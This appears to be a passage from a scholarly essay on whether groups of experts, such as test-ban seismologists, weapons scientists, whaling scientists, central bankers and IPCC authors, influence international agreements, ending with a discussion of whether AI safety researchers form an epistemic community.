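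### Government seismologists, 1976 to 1996

The Group of Scientific Experts worked on the same problem for twenty years with much less conflict. In *The GSE Story*, Console connects the group with two Swedish papers of March 1976 on how states could cooperate to monitor a test ban. That July the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body where governments negotiated arms treaties, set up the group. Governments nominated its members. Svein Mykkeltveit, for example, was Norway's delegate from 1986 and has also advised its foreign ministry, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute.

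The group could share a good deal because its work on earthquake records and communication links required few secrets and no weapon designs. Its mandate also barred it from judging whether the proposed network would be good enough to police a treaty. The experts of 1959 had split over that question because their estimates affected whether a full ban was acceptable. The later group could settle how stations should record and exchange data without taking a position on the treaty.

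The Group of Scientific Experts, which studied how to detect nuclear tests with seismic data, kept working when US-Soviet relations were bad. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in late 1983, but the group adopted its third report unanimously, and its chairman, Ola Dahlman of Sweden, sent it to the Conference on Disarmament (1984). The members then tested their ideas in worldwide exercises. Ringdal (1996), who took part in the group's work, gives the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the four methods that negotiators planned to use to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group's third test went into full operation in January 1995, while governments were still negotiating the treaty.

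The group held its 45th session in August 1996, as governments were completing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, close to the number of posts the experts had wanted in 1958. The group therefore influenced how governments would monitor a ban, and its history shows that government employees from rival states can share methods and standards of proof for a long time. It had much less influence on whether governments wanted a ban. The US Senate refused to approve the treaty in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty has never entered into force.

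The Soviet Union also limited the group's work for a decade. Its delegates resisted the routine exchange of full seismic recordings, rather than just summary measurements, until 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. By then their instructions had changed, though their views on seismology were probably much the same.

### The weapons laboratories of the United States and Russia

Weapons designers know far more secrets than seismologists, and for decades the American and Soviet governments kept their designers apart. *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996), a round table of staff from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes how the designers still followed one another's work. Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii of Arzamas-16, the secret city where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb, both used explosives to create very strong magnetic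 fields. Pavlovskii submitted papers to a conference in 1965, but the Soviet authorities did not let him attend. The two men did not meet until 1982. By then an American team had copied one of Pavlovskii's generators from his published work. Fowler enjoyed their exchanges, perhaps because each was trying to get information from the other.

Official cooperation began with a dispute like the one of 1959. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate had not approved it, and about 160 accusations of cheating were on file in Geneva. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let weapons scientists measure explosions at each other's test sites. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and accurately estimated the yield from the speed of the shock wave along the cable. The teams tested the rock beforehand and were relieved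 when their results agreed. They measured an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988 and a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September, and both times the two sides' estimates matched well.

In 1959 the Soviets doubted data that only the Americans had collected, but in 1988 each side could measure the same explosion with its own instruments, using a method they had agreed on in advance. The scientists still shared standards of proof after working separately for decades, which counts against the prediction that secrecy splits a community. Their separation was not complete, though, because they had read one another's published papers since the late 1950s.

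Both governments controlled what their scientists could learn. Readings taken near a bomb can reveal details of its design, so the two sides spent much of the two years after the experiments working on devices to stop the cables from picking up anything secret. The governments ratified the treaty in 1990. Friendly contact affected some of the scientists. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, told the American Don Eilers that he had once sat on a committee for targeting American cities, and that the job would be harder now that he could picture people there.

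The Soviet scientists proposed joint research, but American officials did not want it. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, began asking the Energy Department in 1990 for permission to visit the Soviet laboratories. In a 2001 interview, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History published as *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, he said he thought the department's officials feared that scientists would get ahead of the diplomats and that Congress would object to sending bomb designers to Russia.

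They changed their minds in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. President George H. W. Bush worried that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would go to work for countries such as Iraq or North Korea. The energy secretary, James Watkins, asked his laboratory directors what to do, and Hecker suggested asking their Russian counterparts. In Moscow, Mikhailov got approval directly from President Boris Yeltsin. The American and Russian laboratory directors visited each other in February 1992.

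The scientists started with unclassified physics and performed their first joint experiment in September 1993. They then moved to a more sensitive problem, guarding and counting the plutonium and uranium at Russian sites. By 1996 annual spending on this work had risen from $2 million to $45 million, and the number of Russian institutes taking part had grown from one to eight.

Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, the last chapter of *Doomed to Cooperate*, argues that the exchanges helped to prevent a catastrophe. He reports no stolen weapons, minimal loss of nuclear material and only a limited loss of experts to other countries. But he ran one of the laboratories and championed the programme. Other American aid went to Russia at the same time, and Russian guards and scientists had their own reasons to prevent thefts. The record is consistent with his claim but does not establish how much the scientists'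 exchanges contributed.

Cooperation between American and Russian weapons scientists had been declining for a decade before it stopped. The Russian government wanted joint science and help with civilian nuclear energy, while the US government cared more about securing Russian nuclear sites. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, neither government would authorise its weapons scientists to meet their counterparts or attend conferences in the other country. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thought the good will between the scientists had survived, but they could not act on it without permission.

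### The exchange with China

In the mid-1990s the American laboratories began a similar exchange with China's weapons laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics. The Energy Department approved it and restricted it to unclassified work on arms control and on protecting nuclear material. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated, at a site in Beijing, methods for protecting such material.

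The programme collapsed the following year. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of spying. Prosecutors charged him with mishandling secret files but not with espionage, and dropped all but one of the 59 charges in September 2000, after he had spent nine months in jail. The most serious alleged theft would have happened before the exchange started, so the exchange could not have been the channel. But few American officials wanted to defend visits to a laboratory that Congress had just accused of theft. The Chinese scientists, insulted by the accusations, also had little reason to continue.

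The American government accepted the risks of working with Russian weapons scientists because it feared they might sell their knowledge, but it saw no comparable danger in not working with the Chinese laboratory.

### Contacts outside government

Some scientists met without official delegations at the Pugwash conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists gathered in July 1957. Participants attend in an individual capacity, though this meant less for the Soviet members, because the authorities decided who could travel. In September 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", to reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea that December and offered to allow three such stations and two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil. The American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections,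 and the governments did not agree on a full ban on nuclear tests.

The most ambitious unofficial project began in May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near the two countries' main test sites. By July American university scientists were recording near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration opposed a test ban and took no part. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy, had access to Gorbachev, whose government had halted testing. The stations showed that Soviet leaders would tolerate foreign monitors near a secret site. But the military still set limits. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during them. Official measurements overtook the project the following year.

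Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history based on Soviet sources and interviews, argues that contacts like these changed Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. In his account, few people made decisions in the Soviet state, so outside ideas seldom reached them, but a scientist whom the leader trusted could get an idea adopted quickly. As the state opened up in the late 1980s, more people could promote ideas, but leaders found it harder to carry them out.

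His argument also qualifies the contrast between official and unofficial experts. Velikhov was useful to the American group because he was part of the Soviet establishment, while the Americans' independence mattered because their own government did not want to take part. Independent scientists on both sides might have spoken more frankly, but they would have been less likely to influence anyone in power in the Soviet Union.

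### When a government removes a dissenter

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, is the best-known American example of what a government can do to an expert who gives unwelcome advice. In October 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that unanimously advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered work to go ahead. Officials suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953, and after a hearing the commission voted four to one in June 1954 not to restore it.

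The Atomic Energy Commission denied J. Robert Oppenheimer a security clearance in 1954 on the grounds of his character and associations. He had been close to Communists in the 1930s and had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the panel that heard the case also criticised his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which he had advised against developing, and the physicist Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, testified against him. Most of the scientists who had given the same advice kept their clearances. Dissent alone was therefore not enough to exclude an expert, but it gave powerful people a reason to use other evidence against him.

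After Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, he kept his views and could still express them, but he could no longer see secret reports or advise the officials who acted on them. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the revocation. A government that nationalised an AI developer could gain the same power to exclude the company's safety staff from secret information and official decisions.

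The Soviet government barred Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design its hydrogen bomb, from secret work in 1968 after a Western newspaper published his essay on peace and intellectual freedom. It exiled him from Moscow in 1980. In the United States, Hans Bethe disagreed with Edward Teller and the Defense Department about nuclear testing in the late 1950s but continued to advise the White House because Eisenhower was interested in a test ban. Experts in a divided government can dissent more safely if one faction wants their advice.

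### Whether contact only followed a thaw

Realists can explain most of these histories without appealing to epistemic communities. On their account, leaders decide to improve relations for reasons of power or cost, and then allow their scientists to meet. When relations worsen, the meetings stop. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of the American and Russian programmes of the 1990s, notes that people have often blamed the programmes' failures on high-level politics and changing national interests.

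Hecker's own account gives realists good evidence. He considered the 1986 Reykjavik summit between Reagan and Gorbachev crucial, and he asked for almost two years to visit the Soviet laboratories before the collapse of the Soviet Union changed his government's mind. The exchange with Russia ended because of Ukraine and the one with China ended in a political scandal in Washington, although the scientists in both were still interested in each other's work.

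Scientific contacts did not always follow the state of political relations. The Group of Scientific Experts kept working through the hostility of the early 1980s. The American environmental group installed its instruments in Kazakhstan while its own government still opposed a test ban, although Gorbachev's rise had already changed Soviet policy. Pugwash survived several crises. But the contacts that survived bad relations either dealt with less secret matters or had no official authority, so they are weaker evidence of what weapons scientists could do.

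Events after relations improved are a better test of the realist reply. In the early 1990s the American government tried two routes to safer Russian nuclear material. Officials negotiated through the Defense Department's aid programme and planned a large storage facility, but suspended work on its protection system in December 1993. Six months later the laboratories signed their own agreement to improve the security of nuclear material, and their programme expanded rapidly. Relations had improved equally for both routes, so the improvement cannot explain the difference. Participants in the round table at Los Alamos attribute the laboratories' success to the trust that their scientists had built through joint research, but they were describing their own programme. The official programme also grew quickly once the Energy Department took it over. Personal ties probably made cooperation faster,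 but governments might have achieved similar results later without them.

Adler and Haas agree with realists that experts' ideas need state power behind them. The ABM Treaty is the best case for their view that those ideas still matter, because better relations alone do not explain why two enemies would agree to leave themselves open to attack. Someone first had to convince the American government that this would make it safer, and the strategists Adler studies had been making that argument for years before relations improved.

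## Comparisons across agreements: how independent the experts were and how much they counted

A historian of one treaty can't easily separate the experts' influence from everything else that favoured the deal. In 1972 the American strategists had a good argument for limiting missile defences, but the Soviet Union had its own reasons to limit them. Comparing many agreements can help if governments controlled some groups of experts more tightly than others.

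The special issue that Haas edited in 1992, *Knowledge, Power, and International Policy Coordination*, is a small comparison of this kind. In its introduction Haas counts "five epistemic and two epistemic-like communities". The two epistemic-like groups are evidently the bank regulators whom Ethan Kapstein studied and the postwar economists whom John Ikenberry studied. Both groups included many government employees, which might seem to be why they did not qualify as full epistemic communities.

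### Bankers, economists and food aid administrators

In the early 1980s several developing countries could not repay their debts to large international banks. Central bankers agreed that a run on one such bank could lead to a global catastrophe and force governments into a massive rescue. But according to Kapstein's *Between power and purpose* (1992), they did not at first agree on how to respond. In Haas's terms, they shared a causal belief but had no common policy enterprise.

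Bank regulators eventually agreed on a single standard for capital adequacy, the amount of its owners' money that a bank must hold against possible losses. The Basel accord of 1988 set it at 8 per cent of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Ordinary company loans counted in full, home mortgages at half their value and the bonds of rich countries' governments usually at zero. A bank with $100 million in each of these three would have weighted assets of $150 million and would need $12 million of capital.

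Kapstein credits the agreement to American and British power and a shared aim. The two countries announced a joint standard in January 1987. Because they ran the world's most important financial centres, Japanese and German banks that wanted to do business there had a good reason to accept something similar. Kapstein does not claim that the bankers were an epistemic community, because they acquired a common policy after two powerful governments had chosen one.

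The Delors Committee, made up of similar people, worked differently at almost the same time. The governors of the European Community's central banks sat on it in an individual capacity, and in April 1989 they unanimously agreed on a report about how to reach monetary union. Even Karl Otto Pöhl, the president of the German central bank and a sceptic about the project, signed it. Cross reports that the political scientist Amy Verdun considers the committee an epistemic community. Speaking for themselves probably made it easier for the governors to agree. The heads of government had also asked them only how to achieve monetary union, which was an easier question than whether to have it.

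Experts who are free from instructions may still disagree. DiLeo, Rudebusch and van 't Klooster, in *Why the Fed and ECB Parted Ways on Climate Change*, describe central banks as a global policy community that has converged to a historically high degree on the norm of independence from politicians. Yet the European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve took clearly different positions on climate change. By contrast, *Understanding the epistemic sources of regulatory convergence* (2026), a conference paper on German financial policy since the global financial crisis, argues that central banks' reliance on scientific research can lead them to contribute to convergence unknowingly. Regulators who read the same research may therefore become more alike without agreeing on a policy to promote.

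The economists in Ikenberry's study did have a policy. In the early 1940s British and American officials disagreed sharply about the postwar economy, especially trade. Economists in both governments, influenced by John Maynard Keynes, moved the talks towards money, where they saw room for agreement. Keynes advised the British Treasury, and his main counterpart, Harry Dexter White, was a US Treasury official. The talks led to the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944, which created the International Monetary Fund. Haas thinks the case marks the limit of expert influence, because the economists could agree only where political feeling was weaker. Cross calls them an influential epistemic community. Both accounts have the economists working for their governments, so the disagreement is about how much influence, and how much distance from politics, a group needs to qualify as an epistemic community.

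The five groups that Haas accepts without reservation also included officials. Raymond Hopkins counts food aid administrators, along with agricultural economists and development specialists, among the experts who changed the rules on food aid. In the 1950s donors gave away their surplus crops under short-term commitments that suited their political and economic aims. The experts argued that free food often reduced local farming and so made hunger worse. They wanted aid to support economic development and long-term food security. Their ideas slowly gained support, and in 1990 Congress revised the American programme along these lines. Haas thinks bureaucracies usually act to protect their budgets and missions. The administrators had both to protect, but they still supported criticism of how their own programme worked.

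These cases suggest that official status did not distinguish epistemic communities from groups that only resembled them. The bankers lacked an agreed remedy, while the economists had one but could apply it to only part of the problem.

### Whale scientists under two majorities

The history of whaling shows more clearly that consulting scientists is different from being influenced by them, because scientists advised the same organisation for decades while their influence rose and fell. Gambell (1993), in *International Management of Whales and Whaling*, traces international regulation from agreements among companies competing in the Antarctic, through the government agreements that soon followed, to the convention of 1946. The convention set up the International Whaling Commission, which Andresen, in *The Volatile Nature of the International Whaling Commission*, says began as a "whalers' club".

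The Commission limited the Antarctic catch in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale equaled two fin whales or six sei whales. The unit reflected how much oil each species yielded. It allowed a fleet to keep killing the rarest whales as long as the total stayed within the limit.

In 1960 the International Whaling Commission decided to appoint three specialists in animal populations, and it later added a fourth. It deliberately chose them from countries that did not send whaling fleets to the Antarctic. They recommended protecting blue and humpback whales and cutting the catch of fin whales steeply. The Commission's members had promised to bring the catch into line with the scientific findings by July 1964, but they did not agree on a large cut until 1965. By then whales were so scarce that the fleets were struggling to fill their quotas. The specialists' independence helped to produce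 a clear answer, but it did not get the whaling countries to reduce the catch while doing so was still expensive.

M. J. Peterson's *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* compares cetologists with the industry's managers and environmental campaigners. She finds that the cetologists shaped particular policy choices only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The managers had more influence before then, and the environmentalists afterwards. The cetologists' most influential period ended with new rules, adopted in 1974, that treated each stock of whales separately. These were based on the assumption that a stock gives the largest sustainable catch at about 60 per cent of its original size. The rules banned hunting if a stock fell more than a tenth below that level, so hunting a stock that had once numbered 100,000 would have to stop when fewer than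 54,000 were left.

In 1982 the Commission voted to suspend all commercial whaling, although its Scientific Committee had not recommended a ban on every stock. The committee then spent years designing a cautious formula for setting catches and unanimously recommended it. In 1993 the Commission declined to adopt the formula, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) attributes much of the Commission's earlier turn towards conservation to better scientific advice. It says that members paid little attention to more sophisticated advice once whaling became a dispute over values.

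Governments nominated most members of the Scientific Committee throughout this period, so this cannot explain why the committee's influence changed. The Commission's membership did change, from a majority that wanted to hunt whales to one that did not. The committee's advice was inconvenient to both majorities at different times, which is some evidence that the committee was not just telling governments what they wanted to hear.

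Peterson argues that the scientists also limited what governments could consider, helping to prevent the most destructive options in the 1940s and 1950s and the most protective ones later. This claim is plausible but hard to check, because it depends on decisions the Commission didn't make. It is also hard to reconcile with how the fleets depleted the Antarctic stocks, unless they would otherwise have depleted them even faster. Peterson gives American power more weight in the two major decisions, in 1974 and 1982, and considers the US government's efforts to make other countries comply central to both outcomes.

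### European officials who work under instructions

Cross's research on the European Union is the best evidence against the prediction that binding instructions remove experts' influence on other governments. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels prepare most decisions for their ministers. Their capitals give them instructions and can punish them for disobeying, and the ambassadors have incentives to bargain hard. According to Cross, their common culture usually keeps them from bargaining this way. They argue for joint action in their reports home and warn their capitals that a case based on national self-interest would not persuade the others.

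Cross found something similar in the European Union Military Committee, where each country's representative is usually a three-star general or admiral. In interviews in 2009, the representatives told her they reached consensus on military advice without difficulty. They had similar training and careers, and took much of their knowledge for granted. When a government sends a firm position that conflicts with an existing consensus, its representative often stays away and sends a deputy to read it out. The position goes on the record, but the other officers can see that their colleague does not want to defend it. Cross also credits the committee with an important part in writing a long-term strategy for Europe's defence capabilities, which she says member states accepted and implemented.

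These officials obey their governments and still influence one another. The experts in Geneva in 1959 did not influence one another, and the setting probably explains much of the difference. The Europeans belong to one union, work in the same city for years and expect to need each other's votes on the next subject. They also agreed on most of what was at stake before they met. A Soviet seismologist had none of these reasons to help his American counterpart, and his government would have regarded such help as disloyal.

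The interviews also have a weakness, because diplomats and officers whose job is to reach agreement have a reason to describe themselves as good at it. A stronger test would count how often governments changed their instructions after the committee had discussed a subject, and compare this with the count for a less cohesive committee working on similar matters. Even if Cross is right about the committee's influence, Haas might question whether the officials she studied are an epistemic community. They share training, manners and a belief that Europe should act together, but it is less clear that they share a theory of what causes a problem and a test of whether the theory is correct.

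Other researchers have tried to list the conditions under which experts persuade governments. Anthony Zito studied the experts on acid rain in the European Union. He chose the Union as an easy test of expert influence because it offers many points of access and welcomes new ideas, though it also offers many chances to block a proposal. He concluded that experts are most likely to have influence early on, when nobody yet knows what a change would cost. In a summary of this literature, Cross adds that experts do better when they have respected numerical data, when the subject is a natural system instead of a social one, and when their rivals are less united. Most of these conditions come from single-case studies, so the researchers could not tell which mattered most.

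### Four projects that compared many agreements

In *Learning to Learn* (1995), Peter and Ernst Haas distinguish instructed delegates from uninstructed expert consultants, who speak for their professions. Lobbyists and the staff of international organisations also take part. Haas and Haas think both sorts of expert used to matter less because they reflected their governments' interests. They now expect experts to change what an organisation tries to do, provided that a coalition of leading states, not just a majority of weak ones, takes up their ideas. They also think learning is rare, since most organisations change their routines without reconsidering their beliefs about causes. They suggest that an international order based on expert knowledge might stay stable for only about ten years.

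*Science and Politics in International Environmental Regimes* (2000), by Steinar Andresen, Tora Skodvin, Arild Underdal and Jørgen Wettestad, is the most direct study of independence. It covers whaling, land-based pollution of the north-east Atlantic, acid rain in Europe, the ozone layer and climate change. It examines how scientists can have enough autonomy to be believed without working so far apart from governments that they may answer questions governments aren't asking. An organisation therefore has to combine autonomy with involvement, for example by letting scientists write an assessment alone and then discuss it with officials.

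They concluded that this kind of design can help governments use scientific findings but cannot overcome a serious conflict of interests. Whaling fits that conclusion well. However, five cases are too few to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the problem. Governments readily gave ozone scientists a good deal of freedom, but ozone-depleting chemicals also had few producers and, before long, substitutes. If governments tend to allow experts more independence where governments have less to lose, independent experts will look more influential than they are.

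*Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), by Edward Miles and colleagues, covers fourteen regimes, including several that deal with fishing, satellites and nuclear weapons. The researchers divided the regimes into phases and parts to obtain more cases, and scored each case on how far states had changed their behaviour and how close they had come to the best available solution. They asked whether the scores depended on how sharply the problem set states against one another, how well people understood it, and how much capacity the regime had to solve it. Their measure of capacity included the skill and energy of leaders, among whom they counted networks of experts.

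Miles and colleagues found that regimes usually achieved some improvement but seldom came near the best solution, and that they did worst where strong conflicts of interest coincided with poor knowledge. The project rated the ozone treaties effective and the whaling commission ineffective. It also rated the Mediterranean Action Plan ineffective, although the plan is Haas's leading example of expert influence. Both judgements can be right if scientists persuaded governments to sign and legislate without making the sea much cleaner. But Jon Birger Skjærseth, who had already criticised the plan, worked on the project, and Andresen, Underdal and Wettestad worked on both this book and the previous one. The books are therefore not independent tests, and the researchers' earlier views of a case may have affected its scores.

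Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn tried to reduce that problem in *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes* (2006). They built a database of 23 regimes and asked specialists on each one to answer the same long set of questions. Where possible, two specialists answered separately so that disagreements would be visible. They found that regimes' own research, monitoring and reviews often improved members' understanding of a problem. This supports Haas's argument about the Mediterranean, where the programme came first and much of the expertise followed. But it also makes the causes harder to separate, because good knowledge may be a result of cooperation as well as a reason for it.

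In 2011 Breitmeier, Underdal and Young compared this database with the one from the Miles project. They found that knowledge of the problem was one of several conditions that affected how well regimes worked, along with the distribution of power, decision rules and the roles of the states that pushed for action or resisted it. A high score for knowledge does not show how independent the experts were, because the excellent data behind it may have come from government laboratories or from university scientists.

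The Global Environmental Assessment project, based at Harvard, studied why governments use some scientific reports and ignore others. In the project's book *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson collected case studies and concluded that a report has influence when its intended users consider it salient, credible and legitimate. A report is salient if it answers a question the user has to decide, credible if it meets the user's standards of evidence, and legitimate if the user thinks the process was fair and took their country's interests into account.

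The distinction helps explain why the same report can persuade one government and annoy another. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, published figures that placed India, China and Brazil among the countries contributing most to global warming. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, two Indian environmentalists, replied the next year that the calculation gave rich countries an unfair share of the credit for carbon that oceans and forests absorb. They also objected to treating methane from poor farmers' rice fields like carbon dioxide from cars. Better measurements would not have settled the disagreement, because much of it was about who was entitled to use the atmosphere. In the Harvard book, Frank Biermann found that Indian officials judged international assessments partly by whether Indian experts had taken part.

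The three qualities can also conflict. Involving more governments usually makes a report more legitimate, but it can make scientists suspect that politicians wrote it. Mitchell and colleagues think the people preparing an assessment should treat it as a long conversation with its users, not simply as a document to deliver. Their evidence comes from close studies of particular reports, so it is better for showing how a report gains or loses influence than for estimating how often this happens.

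### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments and scientists separate roles. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988 to assess published climate research. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau elected by governments selects them. The authors are volunteers, most from universities or research institutes and some from governments. They write the chapters in an individual capacity and answer comments from governments and other experts. The panel's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors.

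Governments have the most control over the *Summary for Policymakers*. Delegates meet for about a week, or longer if they cannot agree, and approve it line by line. When a delegate proposes a change to a sentence, the authors say whether the new wording is consistent with the chapters, and the sentence stays only if everyone accepts it. Governments also accept the underlying chapters but do not negotiate their text, though authors may edit a chapter to make it consistent with the summary. A government can therefore keep a finding out of the summary more easily than it can insert a false one.

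In a 2016 article in *Science Advances*, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of IPCC summaries with the final versions. They found that government review and approval made recent summaries 17 to 53 per cent longer. In the summary they followed most closely, the authors made most of the revisions before the final meeting, in response to governments' written comments, and these mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous. Changes at the meeting itself more often added examples, policy relevance and qualifications. Text became shorter in a few politically sensitive sections where governments could not agree.

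The best-known example is the 2014 summary on reducing emissions. The draft showed how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. Several governments objected, apparently because the grouping could affect what negotiators later expected of them, and the final summary left those figures out. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had removed about three-quarters of his section's text. He thought they had opposed anything that might be inconvenient for them in climate negotiations. The omitted material remained in the chapters, which fewer ministers read.

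Negotiation sometimes weakens the wording of a finding but keeps its main point. In Madrid in 1995, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the conclusion that people were already changing the climate. After a long argument about the adjective, the meeting agreed that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate. When Benjamin Santer, lead author of the underlying chapter, revised it to reflect the review and the summary, critics accused him of altering the science for political reasons. The governments' involvement made the statement more legitimate to diplomats but gave opponents a way to attack its credibility.

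Despite these drawbacks, approval makes it harder for a government to dispute the findings later. A delegate who has agreed to a sentence can't easily claim in a treaty negotiation that his country never accepted it. This helps considerably when oil exporters and small island states have to bargain from the same facts. The ozone treaty's members chose a different method and arranged to receive their technical panels' advice unedited.

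But accepting a finding does not commit a government to a policy. In October 2018 all the panel's members approved a summary on the consequences of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The IPCC has given governments a common account of the problem, but greenhouse gas emissions have continued to rise. Haas's theory predicts that experts will also change what governments want. The panel is an imperfect test of that claim because it is supposed to set out options without recommending a policy. It therefore lacks, at least officially, the common policy enterprise in Haas's definition of an epistemic community.

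The mixed design also protects the work when one government turns against it. In February 2025 the US government kept its delegation away from a meeting of the panel in Hangzhou. Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and co-chair of the group assessing how to cut emissions, could not attend. Her employer could prevent her from doing the job even though her scientific standing was unaffected. American universities then formed an alliance to nominate authors through the American Geophysical Union, an observer organisation. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the panel. American academics could still contribute in a way that federal scientists could not, because an organisation other than the government could nominate them.

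### What the comparisons leave out

Researchers who score many regimes have to reduce each long history to a few numbers, some of which depend on what would have happened without the regime. A formula from game theory, which Frantzi calls the Oslo-Potsdam solution, divides the improvement a regime achieved by the improvement that was possible. Suppose countries would have emitted 100 units of a pollutant without an agreement, the best joint policy would have reduced this to 40, and they actually emit 70. The regime scores 30/60, or 0.5. If they would have cut emissions to 80 anyway because factories were closing, the score falls to 10/40, or 0.25, so an expert group that seems to have achieved half of what was possible may have achieved only a quarter. Young objects that the method leaves out important factors when estimating both the outcome without the regime and the best joint outcome.

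The experts' contribution is even harder to score. A coder can check whether the treaty repeats a committee's recommendation, but the committee may have recommended only what it thought governments would accept. The whaling scientists who asked for more than governments would accept would then look less influential than advisers who asked for very little. Private advice leaves few records, especially inside governments. Coders also know whether the regime succeeded, which makes it tempting to give the experts more credit when it did. Haas and Cross disagree about Ikenberry's economists, which suggests that even careful readers of the same article will not always agree on whether it describes an epistemic community.

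Most of these cases also come from lists of existing agreements, which can make experts look more important than they were. In a hypothetical set of 40 international problems, independent experts advised governments on 30, and 15 of those ended in a treaty. Five of the ten problems without such experts also did. Governments therefore reached a treaty half the time whether or not independent experts advised them, but a researcher who studied only the 20 treaties would find that 15 had independent experts and might conclude that they were almost essential.

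One remedy is to include problems on which governments failed to agree. In *Science and International Environmental Policy* (2006), Radoslav Dimitrov compared the ozone layer and acid rain with deforestation and coral reefs, for which states had not adopted a binding treaty. He found that reliable information about how damage crosses borders mattered more than information about its extent or causes. Scientists knew a good deal about how fast forests were disappearing, but much less about how this would harm other countries. His comparison covers few cases, but it can show what experts knew when no regime followed, which the larger databases of regimes cannot.

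## Whether AI safety experts form an epistemic community: surveys, field studies and joint statements

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a company may build. AI therefore belongs with deforestation and coral reefs in Dimitrov's comparison, as a problem that experts have described but governments have not settled. It is a useful test of Haas's theory because researchers can record what the experts believe before anyone knows whether they will succeed.

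Whether AI safety experts form an epistemic community depends on which experts are counted. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied Haas's idea to AI researchers in general, who have recognised competence and, in Belfield's view, access to the leaders of companies and governments. He reported doubts that researchers were united enough on military AI to play the role that American strategists had played in the ABM Treaty. The safety field is a much smaller group. Some senior scientists from China and Western countries meet to write joint statements, and they most closely resemble the transnational networks in Haas's cases.

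### Shared values

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, traces the safety field's values to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. People with these values have a strong reason to reduce even a small risk of human extinction, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from living. These values are quite specific examples of what Haas calls principled beliefs.

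Ahmed and colleagues examined four sites where the AI safety field develops and spreads its ideas. Members debate the risks of AI on web forums, where newcomers also find advice on careers that might reduce those risks. Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers write papers on making models safer, and often post them on the same forums. Prize competitions pay people for work on problems the field considers important.

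The study criticises these activities for reinforcing one another within a narrow group. Suppose a student joins a campus society, reads that AI could end humanity, takes the career advice and finds a job at an AI company. She now agrees with her colleagues, but the same network chose her reading, advised her and perhaps paid for the society, so her agreement adds little evidence that they are right. A few donors also had a lot of influence. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, made grants to many of the field's organisations. It dissolved when his company went bankrupt that year. The researchers were colleagues at CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre. According to CITP, they think that evaluating the field's claims to knowledge requires understanding how its culture fuses them with moral convictions.

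Ahmed and colleagues call the AI safety field an epistemic community, but they mean a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Haas also requires agreement on causes and on policy, so their use of the term does not settle whether the field meets his definition.

Defenders of the field can reply that every profession recruits and trains its members, and that Cross would see these habits as signs of a cohesive community, which should have more influence. But Cross also warns about experts whose goals seem to come from outside their expertise, and that warning applies here. A minister who learns that many safety researchers came to the subject through a moral movement may discount what they say about the technology, even if it is correct.

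The field may also be no more closed than its critics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, comparing safety research with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. They found that 83.1 per cent of all collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers, so the two groups were almost equally inward-looking. The separation is less complete than these figures suggest, because about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. But the sample leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much safety research appears, so it probably misses some of the insularity that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

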